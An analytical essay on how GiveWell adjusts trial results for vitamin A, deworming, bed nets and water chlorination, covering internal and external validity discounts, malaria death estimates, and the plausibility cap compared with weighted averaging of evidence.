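| How the evidence is treated | Fall in child deaths |
|---|---|
| 19 trials, fixed effect | 12% |
| 19 trials, random effects, halved for publication bias | about 12% |
| 19 trials, random effects, less GiveWell's 25% | 18% |
| 11 large trials, before any discount | 19% |
| 19 trials, random effects, less SoGive's 15% | about 20% |
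| 19 trials, random effects, at face value | 24% |

Restricting the analysis is better than applying a rough percentage discount. A trial with tens of thousands of children is hard to hide, and anyone can dispute the argument by naming one that is missing. However, the argument rests partly on two people's memories, and West ran some of the trials himself. It also addresses only missing trials, so flaws within the 11 remain. GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl — Vitamin A Supplementation (December 2024)* (2025) still includes an internal validity adjustment.

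### More formal methods

Bettle's guide asks researchers to break the discount into parts. They first guess what effect they would expect if they had never seen the study. Then they estimate separately how much low power, design flaws and biased analysis have inflated the result. If the answers are 20, 10 and 15 percent, the factor is

1 ÷ (1.2 × 1.1 × 1.15) = 0.66

and the researcher keeps 66 percent of the published effect. If this still differs from the initial guess, the researcher averages the two, perhaps with three-quarters of the weight on the discounted result. Finally the researcher compares the answer with replication studies. Bettle expects that many trials will need a factor of 50 to 60 percent.

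This method makes it easier to see where two people disagree, and it ties the discount to how well experiments have replicated. It should also make different analysts' discounts more comparable, which matters to an organization that may assess hundreds of programs. Its weakness is that it relies on power, which depends on the unknown true effect. In Bettle's example, a true effect of 0.4 instead of 0.2 would cut the exaggeration ratio from about 3 to 1.65 for the same trial. The percentages for design flaws and biased analysis are still judgments, and findings from laboratory experiments in psychology and economics may not apply well to mass distributions of vitamin A.

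SoGive's approach to deworming is more mathematical. It combines two estimates by Bayesian updating, giving each a weight of one divided by its squared standard deviation:

combined estimate = (a ÷ s² + b ÷ t²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ t²)

Here *a*, 0.64 percent, is the gain in earnings that SoGive would expect from deworming's effect on children's weight, and its standard deviation *s* is 0.8. The long-run Kenyan result is *b*, which SoGive reduced from 10.9 to 3.66 percent because some dewormed children may have taken jobs that others would have got. It kept the standard deviation *t* at 6.61. The formula gives 0.68 percent, barely above *a*, because the Kenyan estimate is so imprecise. Dividing 0.68 by the original 10.9 gives a factor of 6.2 percent. SoGive repeated the calculation for schooling and for cognition and averaged the three results by precision, arriving at 7.2 percent, a little over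 half of GiveWell's 13 percent.

Much of the difference comes from an allowance for displaced workers, not from exaggeration. When SoGive rebuilt GiveWell's calculation step by step, that allowance alone took the factor from 12.7 to 8.6 percent. The formula also leaves room for judgment. If the Kenyan effect shrinks by two-thirds, its standard deviation arguably should too, and with that change the first calculation gives about 9 percent instead of 6.2. SoGive deliberately kept the larger standard deviation to avoid relying too heavily on a single study. Its evidence on schooling comes from the same Kenyan experiment as the earnings result, so those two estimates are not independent. SoGive warns that the answer is very sensitive to the effect of a small childhood weight gain on adult earnings, which is poorly known.

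Still, an explicit calculation lets others find mistakes. While retracing GiveWell's work, SoGive noticed that one of GiveWell's methods should apparently have given 12.7 percent instead of the published 15 percent.

GiveWell has also used calculations like this, but combined them with less formal judgments. This lets its staff take account of things that have no obvious place in an equation, such as how well a treatment's mechanism is understood. GiveWell thinks that specifying a probability distribution for every input would take a great deal of time, would still be subjective, and would move the models out of spreadsheets that donors can read. But nobody outside GiveWell can reproduce a factor that depends on informal judgment, and two staff members might treat similar evidence differently. GiveWell accepts that more formal methods might enforce some consistency. GiveWell's *Context on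 deworming replicability adjustment* gives 5 to 30 percent as the defensible range for deworming, which would reduce a 10 percent gain in income to between 0.5 and 3 percent.

### Whether anyone can check a discount

GiveWell concedes that it cannot check any of these methods against the true effects. It believes that its deworming discount makes the model more accurate, but it cannot know, because nobody observes the true effect of deworming on income. The same is true of most inputs it adjusts, so it cannot show that its own approach is better than the alternatives.

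Replications help a little, because they show that published effects are too large on average. An evaluator that never discounted them would therefore tend to overestimate. But an average factor of 50 or 60 percent is a poor guide to the right factor for any one study. For deworming, the right factor might be zero if the Kenyan result was luck, or well over 13 percent if it was not.

An untestable discount can also end up being used to cover too many doubts. The Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* reports that when the institute questioned how long the gains from deworming last, GiveWell replied in part that it had already applied a conservative discount. If staff chose the 13 percent to offset doubts about whether the effect was real, that discount cannot also cover doubts about how long the effect lasts.

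For vitamin A, the uncertainty is large enough to change funding decisions. GiveWell estimated that the program in Guinea was 11 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, when its funding bar was 8 times. The multiple is proportional to the effect on deaths, so halving that effect would have put Guinea at about 5.5, below the bar. Niger, at 79, would still have cleared it easily. GiveWell says its vitamin A estimates have swung considerably over three years.

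A new trial would be the best test, and GiveWell has discussed one with researchers at the University of California, San Francisco. But GiveWell's median estimate is now that supplements cut child deaths by 4 percent in the places where GiveWell works. Where 100 in every 10,000 children die each year, that means 96 deaths instead of 100, and only an enormous trial could detect that difference. GiveWell found just a few places where fewer than a million children would be enough. A smaller trial that happened to reach significance would very probably exaggerate the effect, which is how the problem began. GiveWell also cannot ethically take supplements away from children who already receive them.

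Even a successful trial would not test the internal validity discount on its own, because it would measure the effect in one place today, after decades of change in child health. If the result matched GiveWell's prediction, the discount and the correction for changed conditions could still both be wrong, with errors that cancel out.

GiveWell is looking for indirect evidence in the meantime. It paid the University of Basel to assess whether researchers could study the effect of adding vitamin A to food. GiveWell expects the results of such a study to be useful, although applying them to supplements would add uncertainty. At the time of the grant, it estimated a 50 percent chance of funding the full study by the end of 2026 and a 40 percent chance that accurately measuring deaths among young children would prove infeasible.

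## Carrying trial results to new places and years

An internal validity adjustment corrects for errors in measuring a program's effect where researchers tested it. GiveWell also has to predict the program's effect somewhere else, often decades later and with a government delivering it. The two effects can differ greatly, which helps explain why GiveWell now expects vitamin A supplements to cut child deaths by about 4 percent, compared with 24 percent in the trials.

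GiveWell adjusts trial results for differences between the trial sites and the places a program would serve, and calls this an external validity adjustment. The disease may kill more or fewer people than it did at the trial sites. The treatment may work differently in the body, or on the insect or parasite it targets. People may be less willing to use it, and a national campaign may deliver it less carefully than a research team did. These conditions can also change over time, so a trial result can become outdated even at the original site.

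### Reasoning from how a program works

GiveWell's staff first list the steps a program needs to work, then ask what local conditions might make the program fail. In *Understanding the gaps between academia and policymaking*, a talk about GiveWell's research, Brown illustrates this with Fortify Health, a charity that helps Indian millers add iron to wheat flour to reduce anemia.

GiveWell had a meta-analysis of 18 trials of iron-fortified food. Staff went back to each trial and calculated how much extra iron people ate, which averaged 1,903 milligrams a year. They expected Fortify Health's customers to eat only 67 percent as much extra iron but absorb 167 percent as much, because the charity uses a compound that the body absorbs much better than most of those in the trials. In wheat products, its absorption rate is about 2.3 times that of ferrous sulfate, a common alternative. Intake alone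 would have suggested a smaller effect than in the trials, but iron affects health only once the body absorbs it.

One more step turned a reduction into an increase, and other steps could change the figure again. Tea hinders iron absorption, and people who are short of iron may absorb more, but GiveWell had no data on customers' diets or iron levels and did not correct for either.

Brown's other example is GiveDirectly's cash transfers, where the same kind of reasoning worked less well. When people in one village receive cash, they buy more and prices rise. Traders then bring in goods from nearby villages, so prices rise there too, and people who received nothing can afford less. The size of the loss depends on how easily goods move between markets. GiveWell therefore gave little weight to a study from the Philippines, where the markets were on different islands. It also needed to know how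 many households lived near the recipients, which GiveDirectly did not record. Staff made a subjective judgment and subtracted 5 percent.

GiveWell now estimates a large gain instead of that small loss, mainly because Egger and colleagues' trial in Kenya showed that neighbors gained far more from recipients' spending than they lost to higher prices.

### The bed-net calculation

The main trials of insecticide-treated bed nets ran between 1985 and 2002. In those that compared treated nets with no nets, deaths among young children from all causes fell by 17 percent. Nets prevent only deaths that malaria causes or contributes to, so where malaria is less common, they should prevent a smaller share of all deaths. In an older model, *Long-lasting insecticide-treated net (LLIN) distributions*, GiveWell multiplied the 17 percent by three factors to account for malaria's share of deaths compared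 with the trial sites, mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, and any other differences.

For Uganda, the calculation is 1.53 × 0.89 × 0.95, or about 1.29. GiveWell therefore expected nets to reduce child deaths there by 17 × 1.29, or about 22 percent, before further adjustments, such as for how many people use their nets. The table shows the same calculation for other countries. Its last column gives the model's estimate, after all adjustments, of deaths averted per 1,000 young children covered for a year.

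| Country | Malaria's share of deaths | Resistance | Other differences | Combined | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 180% | 95% | 95% | 162% | 2.7 |
| Uganda | 153% | 89% | 95% | 129% | 1.9 |
| Guinea | 124% | 68% | 95% | 80% | 2.0 |
| Togo | 86% | 67% | 95% | 55% | 0.8 |
| Chad | 26% | 73% | 95% | 18% | 0.5 |

The combined factor for the Democratic Republic of the Congo is nine times the one for Chad, although both start from the same trials. In the model, young children die about twice as often in Chad as in Uganda, but nets avert less than a third as many deaths in Chad because malaria causes so few of the young-child deaths there.

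GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) takes a different route. It starts from malaria cases, which fell by 45 percent in the trials, and assumes that malaria deaths fall in the same proportion. Only about 70 percent of people in the trials used their nets, so GiveWell divides by 0.70 to get the effect on someone who sleeps under one. It then multiplies by factors for resistance, internal validity and external validity. For Uganda:

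0.45 ÷ 0.70 × 0.886 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.51

A child who sleeps under a net is therefore about 51 percent less likely to die of malaria. GiveWell applies this to a local death rate. It estimates that malaria, directly or indirectly, kills 0.41 percent of young Ugandan children each year. About 70 percent of them already use nets, however, so the rate among the rest must be higher:

0.41% ÷ (1 − 0.70 × 0.51) = 0.64%

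A grant of $1 million buys about 89,000 child-years of protection, which at these rates averts about 290 deaths of children under five.

The explicit external validity adjustment is now just 5 percent, mainly because GiveWell accounts for the large differences elsewhere in the model. For example, GiveWell no longer applies a separate factor for malaria's share of deaths because it uses the local malaria death rate directly. The table shows where the main corrections for Uganda now appear.

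| Difference | Trials | Campaign today | GiveWell's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | Malaria rates at the trial sites | 0.64% of children without nets die each year | Uses the local rate |
| Biology | Resistance less widespread | Resistance common, but newer nets partly overcome it | Cuts the effect by 11% |
| Uptake | About 70% of nets in use | About 63% in use | Cuts use by 10% |
| Delivery and wear | About a year of follow-up, with regular retreatment of nets | Three years between campaigns | Counts 2 years of protection |
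| Anything else | | | Cuts the effect by 5% |

To estimate the loss from insecticide resistance, GiveWell attributes 27 percent of a net's protection to the physical barrier and 73 percent to the insecticide. In Uganda, the insecticide kills only 38 percent as many mosquitoes as GiveWell assumes it did in the trials. An ordinary net therefore keeps 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.38, or 55 percent, of its original effect and loses 45 percent. Nets with an added chemical called PBO lose 4 percent, but GiveWell expects the additive to help in only 82 percent of the country. The average loss is therefore 0.82 × 4 + 0.18 × 45, or about 11 percent.

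This calculation assumes that protection falls in proportion to the number of mosquitoes the insecticide kills, which may be too pessimistic because insecticide can also repel mosquitoes that survive it. GiveWell's *Insecticide Resistance and Malaria Control* reports no high-quality field studies of how much resistance weakens nets. One reason is that researchers cannot ethically run new trials that leave some families without nets.

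The corrections for use and wear also rely on judgment. In some trials, staff visited homes to check that families were using their nets properly. GiveWell has seen nothing as intensive in today's campaigns, so it lowers its estimate of use by 10 percent, a rough guess that fits several surveys. For wear, it estimates that a common brand gives 98 percent as much protection as the trial nets in its first year, 77 percent in its second and 52 percent in its third, which adds up to 2.27 years of trial-net protection. It lowers this to 2.0 because some brands are less durable and some families throw away old nets when new ones arrive. GiveWell assumes that PBO nets last as long as ordinary ones, although it has seen some evidence that the additive wears off faster.

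Conditions have kept changing since that report. *Guide to interpreting this cost-effectiveness analysis*, which describes a later version of the model, lists separate analyses of how fast PBO declines and how many malaria deaths the new vaccines prevent. Vaccines leave fewer deaths for nets to prevent, even if the nets are just as effective.

### How many people die of malaria

The local death rate adds more uncertainty to the Ugandan estimate than the trials do. GiveWell's best guess is that nets there are 15.5 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. That figure varies from 14 to 17 across GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentile range for the effect of nets on malaria deaths, but from 8 to 21 across the range for the death rate, 0.3 to 0.9 percent a year.

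The two main sources of malaria estimates are the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which runs the Global Burden of Disease project. Both rely heavily on models. For countries outside Africa, and African countries with little malaria, WHO estimates deaths by multiplying the estimated number of cases by a fixed death rate per case, according to Our World in Data (2026). IHME estimates malaria cases from a statistical map that predicts how many children carry the parasite in each five-kilometer square of sub-Saharan Africa.

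IHME's estimates of causes of death also rely on verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask relatives about a dead person's symptoms. WHO doubts that these can distinguish malaria from other illnesses that cause fever. IHME's figures imply that malaria kills 0.22 percent of infected young children in Togo and 0.60 percent in Chad. Health care differs between countries, so some of that gap may be real, but GiveWell does not know how much is statistical noise.

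WHO and IHME estimates of malaria deaths once differed widely. GiveWell noted at the time that WHO estimated 394,000 deaths in Africa in 2015, while IHME estimated 629,945, about 1.6 times as many. In 2023 GiveWell commissioned Rethink Priorities to compare the sources. Rethink Priorities found that WHO's figure for 2019 had been 17 percent lower than IHME's, but that WHO had since changed its methods and narrowed the gap. In later estimates for 2021, however, WHO's worldwide total of 619,000 is again about 17 percent below IHME's 748,000. WHO estimates 610,000 deaths for 2024 (WHO).

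GiveWell kept using IHME's figures. The disagreement is largest outside sub-Saharan Africa, where GiveWell does not fund nets, and smaller for young children, who receive most of the benefit. This is a reasonable defense of choosing IHME over the other source, but both could be wrong. *DRC records nearly 30,000 malaria deaths in 2025* (Boechat, 2026) reports that the national malaria program in the Democratic Republic of the Congo recorded 29,938 deaths that year. GiveWell's older model used an IHME estimate of 57,160 for 2019. The comparison shows how much of the total comes from modeling, but it does not show that IHME's estimate is too high, because the years differ and official counts miss many deaths.

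Estimates for past years can also change. The 2023 edition of IHME's project raised its estimates of death rates from all causes at ages 5 to 14 in sub-Saharan Africa from 1950 to 2021 by an average of 87 percent over the previous edition, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*. Both editions cover those years, so the whole change comes from new data and methods. Revisions to malaria deaths at these ages would matter less to GiveWell than revisions for younger children, because preventing deaths among people over five accounts for only 9 percent of the modeled benefits of nets in Uganda, compared with 59 percent for preventing deaths among younger children.

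GiveWell then adds 0.75 indirect deaths for each direct malaria death, again adjusting old trial results to present conditions. The trials imply up to 1.5, but GiveWell uses a lower figure partly because children's general health has improved since then, and partly because researchers may have chosen places with unusually high malaria mortality. Malaria experts suggested 0.5 to 1. Using 1.5 would raise the estimated number of deaths by 43 percent, while using 0.5 would lower it by 14 percent.

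### Two cases where raw data misled the model

Local data can make a prediction worse if they are noisy enough. In December 2023, GiveWell described two examples from its own models.

To measure insecticide resistance, researchers expose mosquitoes to insecticide and count how many die. In many countries, the share that die ranges from 0 to 100 percent across tests. GiveWell averaged all the tests in each country and used the average without further correction. This reduced the estimated effect of nets by 59 percent in Chad but only 14 percent in neighboring Nigeria. Nets therefore appeared about twice as effective in Nigeria, and GiveWell may have directed money away from Chad because of a few unrepresentative tests. In the older model in the table above, the reductions are 27 percent for Chad and 14 percent for Nigeria. The adjustment also depends on which nets a campaign will buy, which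 may explain some of the difference between versions.

GiveWell planned either to use another group's statistical model, which assumes that nearby places are similar, or to pull each country's figure toward a regional average. If it moved the figures for Chad and Nigeria halfway toward their average, for example, the reductions would become about 48 and 25 percent. Nets would look about 1.4 times as effective in Nigeria as in Chad, instead of twice as effective. But when GiveWell last updated its report on nets, in April 2024, it was still averaging test results country by country.

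The other example is rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea and has a vaccine. To estimate what share of diarrhea deaths the vaccine could prevent, GiveWell took IHME's estimates for young children and divided rotavirus deaths by all diarrhea deaths.

| Region | Diarrhea deaths under five | Rotavirus deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar, India | 11,546 | 195 | 2% |
| Bauchi, Nigeria | 10,839 | 3,857 | 36% |
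| Bayelsa, Nigeria | 123 | 39 | 32% |

Taken literally, the figures mean that the vaccine prevents almost no diarrhea deaths in Bihar. Some difference is plausible because India already vaccinates children against rotavirus, which should lower rotavirus's share of the remaining deaths. But GiveWell considers a gap this wide implausible and attributes it to dividing the data by age, region and disease until each estimate is very uncertain.

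As of December 2023, GiveWell planned to correct the shares instead of discounting the final result. It expected the correction to make little difference because rotavirus vaccine provides a small part of the benefit of childhood immunization. The resistance error was more serious because it applied to the entire effect of a net. GiveWell had not yet checked every input in its Top Charity models for similar problems.

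### How well results generalize

Eva Vivalt's *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020) found that the measured effects of similar development programs varied widely from study to study. Programs run by governments also had smaller effects than those run by academics or nonprofits. Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) found that results from the first sites of a program to reduce household energy use in the United States overstated its effect at later sites, partly because utilities with more responsive customers had adopted it earlier.

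GiveWell's adjustments for nets are in the same direction as these findings. National governments run the campaigns, and GiveWell assumes that people use the nets less than they did in trials. It also corrects for unrepresentative sites when it can identify them. For example, researchers seem to have tested PBO mostly where it was likely to work, so GiveWell does not assume that it helps throughout Uganda. GiveWell also uses local death rates, so a trial site with unusually severe malaria does not inflate the estimate for other places.

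It is less clear whether the adjustments are large enough. The 5 percent deduction for remaining differences is a judgment, and the older model applies it equally to every country. A uniform deduction can correct for trials being too favorable on average, but not for nets working unusually well in one country and badly in another. That may matter less for nets than for programs that depend on changing behavior, whose results Brown expects to be harder to transfer.

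A 10 percent deduction elsewhere in the nets model is harder to defend. About a third of the modeled benefits in Uganda come from higher adult earnings among children who avoid malaria. GiveWell bases this estimate on two studies of antimalaria campaigns that did not use treated nets, one in the American South in the 1920s and one in India in the 1950s. Neither study was randomized. The American analysis covered only white men, and the Indian one found gains for men but not for women. Together they suggest that averting one case of childhood malaria raises adult income by 2.15 percent. GiveWell cuts this figure by 70 percent for doubts about the studies but by only 10 percent for differences in setting, leaving about 0.6 percent. As with deworming, the larger deduction may also cover doubts that belong in the smaller one.

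## Water chlorination and the cap on plausible effects

GiveWell estimates how many deaths malaria medicine and bed nets prevent by assuming that deaths fall in the same proportion as malaria cases. It could similarly assume that chlorine reduces deaths from diarrhea by the same percentage as it reduces diarrhea. But some trials of clean water also recorded deaths, and they point to a fall four to nine times as large as this assumption predicts. GiveWell had to decide how much of the difference to believe before it spent tens of millions of dollars.

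Chlorine kills bacteria and viruses in drinking water, though it does little against *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that often causes diarrhea in poor countries. To chlorinate water, GiveWell has mainly funded dispensers and in-line devices. Dispensers are tanks of liquid chlorine beside a shared water point, where people turn a valve to put a dose in their container before filling it. In-line devices treat water as it flows through a pipe, so people don't have to remember to add chlorine.

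### Estimating deaths from diarrhea

GiveWell's *Water Quality Interventions* (2022) sets out the indirect calculation. In poor countries chlorination reduces the risk of diarrhea by about 23 percent, according to a meta-analysis of trials. Gut infections cause about 14.5 percent of deaths among children under five in the least developed countries. If deaths from these infections fall in step with cases, then

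0.23 × 0.145 = 0.033

and chlorination prevents about 3.3 percent of young children's deaths. Diarrhea is proxy evidence here, a measurable result that stands in for the outcome that matters.

Both steps are open to doubt. Researchers usually measure diarrhea by asking parents, who may report less of it to please the people who gave them free chlorine. Nobody has shown, also, that deaths fall in proportion to cases. Clean water might prevent severe illness more often than mild illness, as some vaccines do, or protect children from other diseases.

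### Counting deaths instead

In *Water Treatment And Child Mortality* (2023), Kremer, Luby and colleagues looked for deaths that other researchers had recorded but often not reported. They found 52 suitable trials (53 by one co-author's count) and wrote to the researchers. For 25 trials, the researchers had never collected data on deaths or no longer had it. Researchers did not reply about another nine, and for one the author had died, which left 17 trials. Kremer and colleagues dropped two of these from the main analysis because families in the control group were also exposed to the treatment.

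The other 15 trials covered about 25,300 children. Among those offered cleaner water, 170 of 11,701 died (1.5 percent), compared with 339 of 13,599 in the control groups (2.5 percent). These totals overstate the effect because they combine trials that differed in length and in the local risk of death. Comparing children within each trial and then pooling the results gave an odds ratio of 0.70, with a 95 percent interval of 0.49 to 0.93. Because deaths were rare, 30 percent lower odds of dying means nearly 30 percent fewer deaths. A second statistical method gave 28 percent.

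Almost none of these trials could have detected such an effect alone. In a trial with 1,000 children in each group, where 1.7 percent of children normally die in a year, researchers would expect 17 deaths in the control group and about 15 in the treatment group if the treatment prevented a tenth of deaths. But a count of 17 commonly varies by four in either direction by chance. In *Water Treatment and Child Mortality*, a blog post about the paper he co-wrote, Witold Więcek says that reliably detecting a 10 percent fall would take tens of thousands of children. Only three of the 15 trials showed a clear effect by themselves, and four had no deaths in at least one group.

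The missing trials are a bigger worry than the small ones. A team that noticed fewer deaths in the treated villages would have had more reason to keep and share the records. In that case the 15 trials would exaggerate the effect, however carefully anyone pooled them. Kremer and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Trials with and without data on deaths had similar effects on diarrhea. The five trials with already published data on deaths gave roughly the same answer as all 15. The result stayed statistically significant after they added 15 imaginary short trials with no effect. But tests for publication bias have little power with so few trials, and when Kremer and colleagues assumed that bias existed and corrected for it, the estimated reduction in deaths fell to 17 percent. Selection could therefore explain a large part of the effect, though the corrected estimate would still be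 about five times the indirect one.

The latest version of the paper covers 18 trials instead of 15. Kremer and colleagues now estimate that cleaner water lowers the odds of death by 24 to 27 percent, depending on the method, and they expect a 23 percent reduction in a new study. The additional data reduced the estimate slightly and narrowed its range.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Water Treatment and Child Mortality"*, Sharma Waddington and Masset (2024) rated the paper 50 out of 100 and had major concerns about how the team conducted and reported the review and interpreted its findings for policy. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "A major update in our assessment of water quality interventions"*, Kremer co-founded a charity that later became part of Evidence Action, and Luby sits on Evidence Action's board of advisors. Evidence Action runs the dispenser program, which stood to gain from the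 research. GiveWell helped pay for it. The authors report no financial interest in the results.

### GiveWell's smaller estimate

GiveWell asked two outside experts, one in water trials and one in statistics, to review the analysis. They questioned whether trials of filters or protected springs were relevant to chlorine dispensers. Many of the chlorination trials also gave families safe storage containers, hygiene lessons or a chemical that removes dirt from water, and these extras may have saved some of the children.

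GiveWell therefore pooled trials itself. It included only trials that used chlorine without filtration or dirt removal and that followed children for at least a year. The one-year minimum excludes most small trials, for the same reason that GiveWell relies on large trials of vitamin A. This left five trials. Three large recent ones supplied 97 percent of the weight, and each found between 6 and 17 percent fewer deaths. The pooled estimate was a 14 percent reduction in deaths, with an interval from 32 percent fewer to 10 percent more.

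GiveWell also left out a study that would have changed the estimate substantially. In *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (2021), Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues followed up a trial of free chlorine in rural Kenya and found 63 percent fewer deaths among young children. GiveWell considered this effect implausibly large. It probably is, but excluding a study because of its result is risky, because an analyst who drops surprisingly high results and keeps surprisingly low ones will get an average that is too low.

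| Evidence | Fall in young children's deaths |
|---|---|
| Indirect, from diarrhea | 3.3% |
| Five chlorination trials, GiveWell | 14% |
| 15 trials, if corrected for assumed publication bias | 17% |
| 18 trials, latest version | 24–27% |
| 15 trials | 28–30% |
| Kenyan follow-up study alone | 63% |

The 14 percent figure is not statistically significant. GiveWell uses it anyway because it already thinks chlorine saves lives, since chlorine reduces diarrhea and diarrhea kills children. It uses the trials to estimate how many lives, and an imprecise estimate is more useful for that than none. This is reasonable, but the argument from diarrhea supports only some reduction in deaths and is no reason to prefer 14 percent over 4 percent.

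For each program, GiveWell lowers the 14 percent to allow for the extras that some families received, then adjusts for local rates of gut infection and for how many people chlorinate their water. In 2022 this process, including the cap described below, gave reductions of 6 to 11 percent. Dispensers in Kenya had the smallest reduction and in-line devices in Kenya the largest, mainly because more people drink chlorinated water when a device adds the chlorine for them. The indirect method would have given 2.9 percent for the in-line devices. GiveWell's figure implies that for every child saved from a fatal gut infection, clean water saves about 2.7 others from dying of something else.

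### How the cap works

Because the trials implied so many additional survivors, GiveWell set a plausibility cap, an upper limit on the effect based on indirect evidence. The rule is

effect used = the smaller of the direct estimate and the cap

To set the cap, GiveWell supposed that clean water reduces deaths from every infectious and nutritional disease by the same percentage as it reduces diarrhea. In symbols:

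cap = S × D × I × A

S is the share of young children's deaths that these diseases cause. D is the reduction in diarrhea in trials, I is a discount for flaws in those trials, and A adjusts for how many people use the chlorine. Więcek, in *A few comments on cost-effectiveness of water quality interventions*, traces the figures for dispensers in Kenya through GiveWell's spreadsheet. S is 68.6 percent, which includes half of a category of newborn deaths that GiveWell guessed were related to infection. D is 19 percent, lower than the 23 percent above because GiveWell allows for parents underreporting diarrhea. I is 0.9, a figure to which GiveWell says it had not given much thought, and A is 0.49. Multiplying these rounded inputs gives

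0.686 × 0.19 × 0.9 × 0.49 = 0.057

or 5.7 percent. Więcek reports the cap as 5.6 percent, and the difference is presumably rounding. The direct estimate for the same program was 6.1 percent. Since that is above the cap, GiveWell used 5.6 percent, which lowered the estimated number of children saved by about 8 percent.

GiveWell describes the cap as a way to exclude implausible values, not as a best guess, and says that even an effect as large as the cap requires optimistic assumptions. But when the direct estimate exceeds the cap, the model uses the cap as its estimate. The result then depends only on the effect on diarrhea and a guess about which other diseases clean water prevents, and no longer on the trials that counted deaths. For example, if a new trial had raised the direct estimate for Kenyan dispensers from 6.1 to 9 percent, the model would still have used 5.6 percent.

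### Averaging the two kinds of evidence

Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present proposed an alternative in one of the two winning entries in GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work. They treated the direct and indirect calculations as two uncertain estimates of the same effect and averaged them, giving more weight to the more precise one, as SoGive did for deworming.

They first put the excluded Kenyan study back into the pooled analysis, which raised the reduction from 14 to 19 percent. With other changes, the direct estimate for Kenyan dispensers became about 8 percent. For the indirect estimate, they replaced GiveWell's 68.6 percent with a range of possible shares centered on 42 percent. They treated GiveWell's figure as near the top of that range, two standard deviations above the center. After further adjustments, the indirect estimate was about 3.5 percent. The weighted average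 of the two estimates was 4.6 percent.

In *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions*, Więcek objects to the cap as an "arbitrary truncation" and thinks averaging is better in principle. But an equally weighted average of 8 and 3.5 would be 5.75, so Romer and Romer Present's model had to put about three-quarters of the weight on the indirect evidence to get 4.6. Więcek finds that hard to accept because the direct evidence measures the outcome that matters, although he admits he may be biased as a co-author of the meta-analysis.

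The weights depend on each estimate's stated uncertainty. A count of rare deaths has a wide, calculable margin of error. The indirect estimate looks more precise partly because it uses a fairly narrow assumed range for the share of deaths that clean water can affect. No trial has measured that share, and Więcek reran the model with other assumptions about it.

| Share of deaths that clean water can affect | Combined estimate |
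|---|---|
| Centered on 42%, as in the contest entry | 4.6% |
| Same center, with extreme values more likely | 5.1% |
| Anything from 10% to 75%, equally likely | 5.1% |
| Same center, twice the spread | 5.5% |
| Centered on 68%, with little spread | 6.8% |

Doubling the spread brings the answer almost back to GiveWell's 5.6 percent without changing the central guess. The model also treats the two estimates as independent, though all the trials that counted deaths measured diarrhea too. If chance made a trial's results look too good on one measure, it probably did so on the other. When Więcek allowed for a strong correlation, the combined estimate rose from 4.6 to just above 5 percent.

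### When the two methods disagree

A cap ignores the indirect evidence until the direct estimate crosses the line, and then ignores the direct evidence. An average uses both throughout. The next table applies each method to four possible direct estimates, with the cap at 5.6 percent and three-quarters of the weight on an indirect estimate of 3.5 percent. (The direct estimates are invented, except that 8 percent is close to the contest entry's figure.)

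| Direct estimate | With the cap | With the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.9% |
| 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 8% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| 16% | 5.6% | 6.6% |

Averaging and capping give the same estimate only when the two kinds of evidence agree, or when the trial result is at the one higher value where the average equals the cap. If the trials find almost no effect, the average raises the estimate because it includes the evidence that chlorine reduces diarrhea and that diarrhea kills children, while the cap leaves the estimate unchanged. If the trials find a very large effect, the average can exceed the cap.

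The cap also biases results downward, because it corrects only overestimates. Suppose a program prevents 5 percent of deaths, and trials are equally likely to find 1 percent or 9 percent, which average to the true effect. A cap of 5.6 percent reduces the 9 to 5.6 and leaves the 1 unchanged, so the average falls to 3.3 percent. The estimates are then a third too low on average, even though the true effect is below the cap. A floor under very low findings would offset some of this bias, but GiveWell's rule doesn't include one.

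GiveWell defends the cap by arguing that its findings are probably not right on average. In a reply to Więcek, the architect of its chlorination model lists reasons the trials may overstate the effect, including unpublished results and more frequent contact between researchers and the treated families. Overestimates are also a bigger risk than underestimates for a funder that picks the programs with the highest estimates, because overestimated programs are more likely to be funded. These are good reasons to lower the direct estimate, but they apply equally to estimates slightly above and slightly below the cap, so they support a discount or an average better than a cutoff. GiveWell had also already excluded the most favorable study and applied a discount for the extras in the trials, which makes it harder to tell whether the cap was correcting a remaining error or one it had already corrected.

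Averaging can also be biased, because if clean water prevents many deaths from other diseases and the indirect estimate undercounts them, the average will be too low. For Kenyan dispensers, the choice of method has a limited effect, since most of the defensible estimates lie between 4.6 and 7 percent. GiveWell also said in its reply that later estimates had fallen below the caps, so the caps no longer affected its results, and that it was considering other ways to combine the evidence.

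### Why clean water might prevent other deaths

Cities in the United States and Europe began filtering and chlorinating their water in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and deaths seem to have fallen by more than the drop in waterborne disease could explain. Researchers call this the Mills-Reincke phenomenon. Seven of the eight relevant studies GiveWell found supported it. Among diseases not spread by water, pneumonia and tuberculosis declined most consistently. In the studies that estimated deaths among children under five, the median reduction was about 12 percent, close to GiveWell's figure from modern trials, but results ranged from an 8 percent increase to a 54 percent reduction.

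Repeated diarrhea may leave children malnourished and less able to survive other infections, and there is some observational evidence for each step. The trials offer less support, since five of the six that measured children's growth found no improvement. But four of those five did not reduce diarrhea either, so they could hardly test whether reducing it improves growth.

Part of the gap may arise because the Global Burden of Disease project assigns each death a single cause. If a child weakened by diarrhea dies of pneumonia, the project may attribute the death only to pneumonia, even though clean water could have saved the child. The 14.5 percent in the indirect calculation would then be too low.

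GiveWell also asked three researchers whether its estimates of 6 to 11 percent were believable. All three, including Luby, a co-author of the meta-analysis, said yes, though Robert Black of Johns Hopkins University put 11 percent near the upper limit. The old studies were not randomized and took place in cities where the diseases were very different from those in rural Kenya today, so they make a large effect more credible but don't show how large it is there. Some of the gap may still be due to chance or selection in the trials.

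### The grants and the missing trial

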